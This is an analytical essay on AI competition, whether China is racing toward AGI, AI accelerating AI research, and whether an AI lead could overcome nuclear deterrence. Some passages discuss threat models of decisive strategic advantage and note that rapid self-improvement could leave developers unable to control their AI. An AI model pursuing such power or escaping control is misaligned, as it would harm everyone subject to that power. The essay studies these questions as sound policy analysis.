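A business that uses a model through a programming interface can often switch to a competitor's by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic needs to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that switching becomes almost impossible. He lists this among the hurdles it faces, which suggests he thinks it hasn't done so yet.

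PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 40% more than a year earlier, and that more than 1,000 of them were paying over $1 million a year. This growth may be a sign of loyalty, but it doesn't necessarily mean customers are locked in, because a company that doubles its use of AI also doubles the amount it could save by finding a cheaper supplier.

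*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating", and said some open models were just as good. He is one executive and may be wrong about their quality, but customers only need a cheaper model to be good enough for the job.

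A rival can develop a model more cheaply by distilling the leader's models or hiring its staff, because it avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments. Any company with enough chips can also run an open-weight model and sell access to it without developing its own. Companies selling access to the same model can compete only on price and service, which pushes the price toward the cost of the computing power. A company with a closed model can charge more only to the extent that its model is better.

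All this makes it hard for a leader to hold the market unless it keeps improving its model quickly. A company whose model is three months ahead may be able to charge a high price for three months, but then it has to pay for another improvement. Recursive self-improvement might let a leader do this indefinitely, which is presumably why Anthropic's plan depends on it.

### How the 2023 forecast turned out

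First place on LMArena changed hands repeatedly in 2025. On this website, people vote on AI models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, OpenAI with GPT-5 in August, and Google again with Gemini 3 Pro in November. These are only some of the changes, and other tests ranked the models differently.

The turnover had become faster by the autumn of 2026. In late October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complains that the public could not use the new model but notes that it was a large improvement over one Google had released only two weeks before. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest release. Public rankings leave out whatever companies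 keep to themselves, so one company could have a larger lead that outsiders cannot see.

Customers also moved between companies. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that OpenAI's share of business use of language models had fallen from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half. Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic has gone from second place behind OpenAI to first, "for now". But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, even though its revenue grew by nearly half.

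This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that an early lead locks in customers. OpenAI had the most famous product in the industry and, in 2023, far more revenue than Anthropic, which had almost no sales when it wrote the deck. In three years, Anthropic took first place among business customers from OpenAI.

Prices for a given level of ability fell sharply. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, a model of similar ability. That November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of the previous version. A year later, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Anthropic's best models as a coding agent, at half the cost per task. Customers' total bills can still rise because agents use far more text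 than chatbots did. But a company with no serious rivals would have had little reason to cut prices this much.

New competitors, including DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, were founded in 2023. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models. Other companies gave up, including Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft less than a year later. Character.AI stopped building its own large models after a deal with Google in 2024. The cost of training probably pushed out small companies, while large companies and some well-funded newcomers kept going.

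The deck looks wrong so far if read as a forecast that one company would pull away. It holds up better as a forecast about a small group, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were at the top in 2025 and are still there at the end of 2026, and each new generation of models costs more to train. But if Moonshot can get within three months of them, "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" considerably exaggerates even the group's lead.

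The forecast hasn't quite reached its deadline, because it was about the generations of models after those of 2026. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement soon can reasonably say that the real test is about to start. But Anthropic doesn't have a large lead going into it. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that the company will probably have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it most needs one.

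### What stock prices and spending say about investors' beliefs

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, investors panicked and Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The drop erased about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The power companies Constellation and Vistra fell by more than 20%, while Meta, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, rose slightly. Nvidia recovered about half of the lost percentage points the next day.

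Most of the companies whose shares fell were suppliers, which were supposed to be safe whichever developer won. Investors seem to have feared that if one developer could build a strong model cheaply, its competitors would need fewer chips and less electricity. They might also have reasoned, as in the example of the five firms, that a cheap rival makes the prize smaller and so gives developers less reason to spend. Stock prices alone can't distinguish between these two worries, and they couldn't directly show what investors thought of OpenAI or Anthropic because neither company had publicly traded shares.

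Private investors gave a clearer answer, valuing Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, five weeks after the panic, and at almost sixteen times that by June 2026. These investors had seen a Chinese company nearly match the leading American models for a fraction of the price. They either expected the leaders to pull away later or thought several companies could become very valuable at once.

The big technology companies didn't cut back either. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The combined total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

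Anthropic has committed more relative to its size. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. The payments are presumably spread over many years, but at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would take nearly twelve years to cover them. Anthropic can afford this only if it grows a great deal, though it doesn't need to be the only company that does.

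Spending on this scale is strong evidence that these companies expect AI to be enormously valuable, but much weaker evidence that they expect one of them to get all the value. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it will make money from Claude even when Claude is beating Gemini. Google would have little reason to help a competitor if it expected a single company to get everything.

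## Does China's government believe it is in this race?

China's leaders describe AI as a competition between countries and want China to do well in it. There is much less evidence that they expect AGI soon or think the first country to build it will win for good. Their national plans focus mostly on getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. But several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, and governments in China support research institutes with the same goal.

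### What the plans ask for

The State Council's 2017 plan, which alarmed Washington, aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. Its other aims, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, included combining AI with "the economy, society and national defence" and increasing "comprehensive national power". These aims describe a contest for a national lead that is partly military. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) found only one passing mention of AGI in the plan, in a line about research on mathematical models.

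The AI+ Initiative is the government's main program for spreading AI through the economy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces it to the government's work report for 2024, and the State Council issued detailed instructions in August 2025. The targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet both targets with the models already on sale. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the initiative, and he compares it to the Internet+ program of 2015. He writes that nobody "won" the internet and that the question was who could make the most of it.

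The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes slightly further. After a list of technologies that includes AI agents and robots, it calls on the country to explore development paths for general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one contributor noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and thought the planners probably didn't understand what it meant. They may instead have understood it and disagreed about its importance. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break American export controls, especially on chips, but only asks the country to "explore" AGI.

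### One Chinese term with two meanings

The term in these documents, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, as opposed to a program that only recognizes faces or plays Go. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. A later article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can handle many kinds of tasks and described the technology as still at an early stage.

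Chan takes this as a sign that the leaders meant something fairly ordinary. The article only partly supports this reading, because it also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to reason from one case to another as people do. Chinese executives use the same term for AI with human-level abilities. Translating the term therefore can't settle what officials want, and their budgets are a better guide.

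ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 staged debate between a believer and a skeptic, describes a funding round in which China's industry ministry listed AGI as a priority alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to build data centers with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

### Why Beijing might not mind coming second

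Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals" in five years' time. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On this view, a country benefits from AI by using it widely, and it doesn't matter much who invents the best version.

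Many Chinese technologists also expect to catch up with whoever is first, which gives them little reason to fear a winner-take-all outcome. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent scientist formerly at OpenAI, said that once someone proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, and he gave electric vehicles as an example.

Chan also writes that a government in a hurry would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, gather the country's computing power in one place, and keep its best models secret. Instead, Beijing has limited chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, left data centers to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

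The chip decision is the best evidence of the three, because it deprived Chinese developers of computing power they could have had immediately. An official who expected AGI to decide everything soon would be unlikely to accept that loss. Open-weight releases are much weaker evidence, since a country that is behind has no lead to protect and gains users by giving its models away.

The lack of a giant state data center is also hard to interpret. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks has to learn by acting in the physical world. A government that took his advice could pursue AGI seriously without building data centers on the American scale.

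Private spending is also lower in China than in the United States. Alibaba has promised about $53 billion over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while Amazon planned about $220 billion for 2026 alone. ChinaTalk's believer answers that Chinese companies would build bigger clusters if export controls let them buy the chips. The skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them across many small ones.

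Chinese regulators have also been willing to make companies wait. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but could not release it to the general public for months, until officials had finished their rules and licensed it. Regulators may be less willing to delay the training of a more powerful model than the release of a product.

Even so, Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks the Chinese government sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Beijing's attitude also changes. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) traces a cycle since 2017 in which leaders tightened or loosened control over AI depending on how confident they felt about Chinese technology and how well the economy was doing. A description of Chinese policy from 2025 may therefore be out of date by 2028.

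### The evidence that China is racing

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party wants both AGI and widespread use of AI, rather than choosing between them, because widespread use pays for research and better models are then useful everywhere. It lists local programs that have AGI as an explicit goal. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed Zhu's institute in 2020. Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a general AI competition, and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields for researchers to work on.

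These programs show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, which skeptics do not always acknowledge. The claim that AGI is central to national strategy is less convincing. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in an important 2018 speech but says he "presupposed" the ambition. It also counts large language models in factories as a form of applied AGI, a definition so broad that almost every government would be pursuing AGI.

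Jamestown also quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The translator added "decisive", and the Chinese is closer to "get in early and gain an advantage". Xi was clearly talking about competition, but the original doesn't suggest that one country will win permanently.

Chinese companies are much more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Tang Jie of Zhipu wants to plan for it and "lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to pass AGI and become a superintelligence that improves itself, as do American believers in an intelligence explosion. Robin Li of Baidu, however, said that the best models were far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

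DeepSeek's staff also feel they are in a race, though mainly against other companies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to overtake him at his own specialty within a year. Liu says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same systems without him. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially doesn't want the American company Anthropic to be one of them.

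The government's largest AI-related effort is in chips. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) said that China is running a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. Chips would be essential in a race to AGI, but they are also essential for phones, cars and missiles. Chan says the American controls on Huawei and on advanced chips made the program urgent.

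Public plans are least helpful on military use. Chan told the committee that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and the Commerce Department gave similar reasons for its 2022 controls. An army can want better targeting and faster decisions without expecting AGI, and generals who did expect it would probably not say so publicly.

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. Chan considers such copying serious but says that it can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. The accusation is good evidence that these companies want to catch up quickly and cheaply. It is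 weaker evidence about the government, although Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials in talks had defended distillation as a standard technique.

Some of Beijing's aims could be secret. Chan argues that a government hiding an AGI program would have told its companies to stop talking about AGI, but their talk could equally provide cover for a military project. A better argument against a secret program is that national plans instruct thousands of officials, who can't work toward a goal they haven't been told about. A program with only a few people could avoid that problem, but it would still need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide.

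Xi (2026) spoke of openness and cooperation in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July address to foreign guests at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A year earlier, he had told the Politburo to gain an advantage. He may have meant both, but what leaders tell their own officials is usually a better guide to policy.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one. Amadori and colleagues quote his reasoning that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story, and that many of its promoters gain from it through investment or looser regulation. Rendall and colleagues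 largely agree, saying that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it keeps loosening its chip controls.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. On the public evidence, he is probably right. His claim is narrower than his title suggests, since he doesn't deny that China competes with the United States in AI. Xi's speeches show that it does.

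The best reply is that the danger doesn't depend on China racing. Suppose some level of AI would let its owner overpower everyone else, and a Chinese company reaches it while trying to sell better software. The government could take over the company within days, and the United States would face the same danger as if Beijing had planned it for years. China's best models are only about three months behind America's, so the government would also start from a strong position if it decided to race. Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument when he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI.

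This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that China is racing with the claim that it might start. That possibility is a good reason to protect American models from theft and to watch for the signs on Chan's list. It gives much less support to the argument that America has no time for safety testing because China is already racing.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's program before. In August 1958, ten months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Historians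 later learned that only about four missiles had been ready for use at the time. By the end of 1962 the Soviets still had only a few dozen, and the United States had more.

The 1958 analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and had few photographs showing how many they were actually producing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet missile was so large and awkward that he chose to build very few and wait for a better one. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates.

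Some of the same things have happened with AI. Altman told officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", but they could not find one. A commission called for an American version without publishing evidence that China was racing. In both cases, people treated a rival's general ambition as proof of a specific program, and some of them stood to gain from the alarm.

But Americans can judge Chinese AI far better than they could judge Soviet missiles, because anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them. The uncertainty is mainly about what Beijing intends and whether it is hiding anything. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. The missile gap is a reason to ask for evidence before an expensive response, but it doesn't show that China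 is weaker than people fear.

### How Chinese commentators saw the American slowdown debate

American race language had already caused trouble for Chinese supporters of AI safety. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

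In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the hostile response from China's commerce ministry. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and serve no one.

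Two articles in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* went further. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who thought the desire to contain China was pushing safety out of American policy. He warned that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic safeguards. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented Amodei and the American officials who opposed him as sharing the aim of keeping China behind. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

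*Global Times* publishes what the party wants readers to hear, so these articles are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. The same articles that criticize the idea of a winner also boast that China has nearly closed the gap. Qi cites a difference of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. Even a Chinese official who had never heard of decisive strategic advantage could see that this offer would leave China behind.

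## Would the first to build far more capable AI gain a lasting advantage?

A lasting advantage depends on fast progress, a long enough lead, a way to turn better AI into power, and rivals who cannot undo the result. Evidence of fast progress grew much stronger during 2026. AI now speeds up AI research at the leading companies, although people still direct the research. The other conditions look harder to meet. Followers are only months behind, nobody has shown how AI could disarm a nuclear-armed country, and China has factories and power plants that an American lead in software would not take away.

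### How much does AI speed up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents had put in less time than the staff. The paper also reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

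Anthropic gives similar evidence in *When AI builds itself*. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold eleven months later.

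The evidence that Claude can choose what to work on is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, then had its models propose a next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved, and the judge was another Claude model.

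Making coding eight times faster can speed up research by much less. If coding takes up half the time in a research project and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only twice as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to become free and work out what the results mean.

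The evaluation group METR spent August to October 2026 measuring AI's overall effect on the pace of model development at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its rough guess was that AI caused 80% of the speedup. Working on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

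This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it covers one company and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. On benchmarks, Anthropic's own models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind in 2025, some of its later speed may have come from catching up.

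Epoch AI, a research group outside Anthropic, found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI research relies heavily on both, so even a narrow acceleration could lead to further acceleration. It is weaker evidence of how fast AI could improve a missile or a shipyard.

### A jump or an explosion?

A doubled pace of progress might be a one-time jump, or each gain might speed up the next. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put METR's estimate into its own forecasting model. Globaia reports that 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the jump happened only once, and four to five years' worth if the gains compound. METR's data don't yet show which is happening.

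Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that no new bottleneck appears.

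AI progress has sped up before without any such loop. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That acceleration came from a new way of building models. A similar discovery could explain part of the latest acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

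Whether a loop explodes depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If AI capability takes 12 months to double and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the first five doublings take about 33 months and the next five take less than six months. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the fifth alone takes more than two years.

Researchers at Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, have studied this question in the most detail. In "Three types of intelligence explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building and running the factories that make chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories, and it would favor whichever company was already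 ahead. The two hardware loops would start more slowly and spread power among the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

Rendall and colleagues quote another Forethought paper, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which concludes that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. In a 2023 survey, more than half of AI researchers gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The skeptics' best reply is that technological progress takes more than ideas. People also have to test new drugs, get permission to build power plants and persuade organizations to change.

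Davidson has applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that one could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one keeps the same relative lead. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more of both and may grow faster because it is larger. Suppose two economies have sizes of 1 and 2, and each has an annual growth rate of 10% times its size. The smaller starts at 10% and the larger at 20%, and both rates rise as the economies expand. After five years, the larger is about 4.6 times the size of the smaller.

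A modest lead could become permanent this way without a secret weapon, but only if the smaller economy grows on its own, without learning from the larger one or trading with it. Poorer countries have usually found it easier to copy richer ones than to invent everything themselves, which is partly how China grew so quickly. In the model, the advantage also goes to the country with the most robots and factories, which may not be the country with the best AI.

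An intelligence explosion could also leave nobody in control of the resulting AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its AI, and that control becomes harder when each generation of AI rapidly builds the next. Faster progress would therefore widen the leader's advantage but make the leader less likely to be able to use it.

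### How far behind are the followers?

Sebastian Raschka's estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind also measures China's lag in publicly available models, unless a Chinese company has a better closed one. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it at six to seven months in October. These figures leave out unreleased models, so the real lags could be longer.

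A follower that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. The best score on Epoch AI's index is rising 14 points a year, so a follower three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If progress were four times faster, the same lag would be 14 points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its GPT-5 of August 2025. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, about 29 points a year, a three-month lag is about 7 points.

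The lag might change, however. If it exists because a Chinese company needs three months to study a new American model, collect its outputs and train a copy, it may shrink only a little as research speeds up, and the gap will grow, as in the example. But the follower might instead be behind because it has not yet had certain ideas. Its own AI, only slightly worse than the leader's, will help it find them sooner. If the gap stays at 3.5 points while progress is four times faster, the lag shrinks from three months to about three weeks. In 2019, Kokotajlo overlooked this difference between a lead in time and a lead in ideas.

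A follower whose research did not speed up would fare much worse. Its research could fail to speed up if the leader stopped releasing its best models and the follower lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers of its own. If the follower kept gaining 14 points a year while the leader gained 56, the gap would grow from 3.5 points to 45.5 in one year. That gap would be nearly as large as the 52 points the best score gained from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

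China is short of AI chips. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, estimates that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones despite the shortage. But when AI agents do the research, a company with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The chip shortage may therefore hold China back more in 2027 than it has in the past few years.

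Even so, three months is short compared with the leads that have won wars. Military technology would have to advance 80 times faster than usual for a three-month lead to equal the 20-year lead in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of a century of progress in a decade, three months would equal two and a half years. Aschenbrenner had in mind a lead of a year or two, which would equal 10 to 20 years at that rate. His argument holds only if the United States gets much further ahead than it is now, or if the explosion is far faster than the one Forethought considers likely.

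### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would first have to make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overcome all its defenses. It quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

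James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a lasting advantage is unlikely. His chapter appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons changed war, he writes, because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has been unable to make it give them up.

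An attacker could try to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or stop the order to fire from getting through. AI might help with all three.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine readings from sonar, satellites and underwater drones to track them, and similar methods could find truck-mounted missile launchers. But an attacker must find and destroy nearly all of these weapons at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 of them and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance for each one.

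An attacker can never rehearse a disarming nuclear strike against the real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the task harder with cheap decoys. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. A country that felt threatened enough might hide weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's territory.

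Missile defense looks harder still. Interceptors have to stop almost every warhead, whereas the attacker can add decoys, fire more missiles or use ones that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defense. Fearon adds that if smugglers can get large quantities of drugs into a country, they might also get a small nuclear device in.

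An attack on command systems is the most worrying possibility. A single flaw in a communications network could disable many weapons at once, so the calculation that assumes 100 independent targets would not apply. The attacker also would not need to build thousands of interceptors or sensors. Open-weight models are also unusually far behind in cybersecurity. Fearon replies that governments already keep much of this equipment off the internet and could isolate it further. They could also use printed tables of random codes to authenticate orders. Even a successful attack would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government that owned them.

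Fearon's countermeasures seem sound, but the defender needs time to adopt them. Governments take years to build submarines and replace command networks. If an intelligence explosion gave one side a new kind of cyberattack within weeks, the other side would have to rely on the defenses it already had. Fearon acknowledges that delays matter, at least in conventional war, where a new way of targeting weapons might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash an enemy's leaders, though he points out that nuclear strategy would not be the main problem in that case.

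Nobody can list the limits of a mind far better than their own, as people who expect a breakthrough could point out, but this gives a government little to plan with. Fearon observes that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it makes little sense, because no system of accountability could make such power safe, even in the hands of one's own government.

The attacker would face delays too, because software may improve in weeks but the sensors and missiles for a disarming strike have to be manufactured. An attacker would also need to be extraordinarily confident of success, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. A leader who believed that AI had cut the likely loss from a hundred cities to three would still have strong reasons not to attack. On present evidence, a lead in AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. Most of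 the remaining risk comes from a possible attack on command systems.

But nuclear deterrence leaves a lot unprotected. It works best when a country's own survival is at stake, and much less well for protecting a disputed island or an ally. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader might still be able to coerce most of the others. Fearon expects AI to favor defenders in conventional war because attacking troops have to leave cover to take ground, but a poor country facing far better drones might not benefit much. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts China as nearly disempowered if its ruling party loses office or if China is no longer a great power. China's nuclear weapons make it unlikely that the party would be removed by force, but they would do much less to stop a decline in China's relative wealth and influence.

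### What the American nuclear monopoly bought

For four years, only the United States had the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon in the world. It used two against Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. People imagine this kind of lead when they talk about a decisive strategic advantage.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did have value. It helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the bombs mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home while promising to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. Fear of the bomb may have made Stalin more cautious.

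But the American monopoly on atomic bombs did not make the Soviet Union obey. In 1946 the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have left the United States with its bombs until the controls were working. They tightened their grip on Eastern Europe and backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June they blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he answered the blockade itself by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

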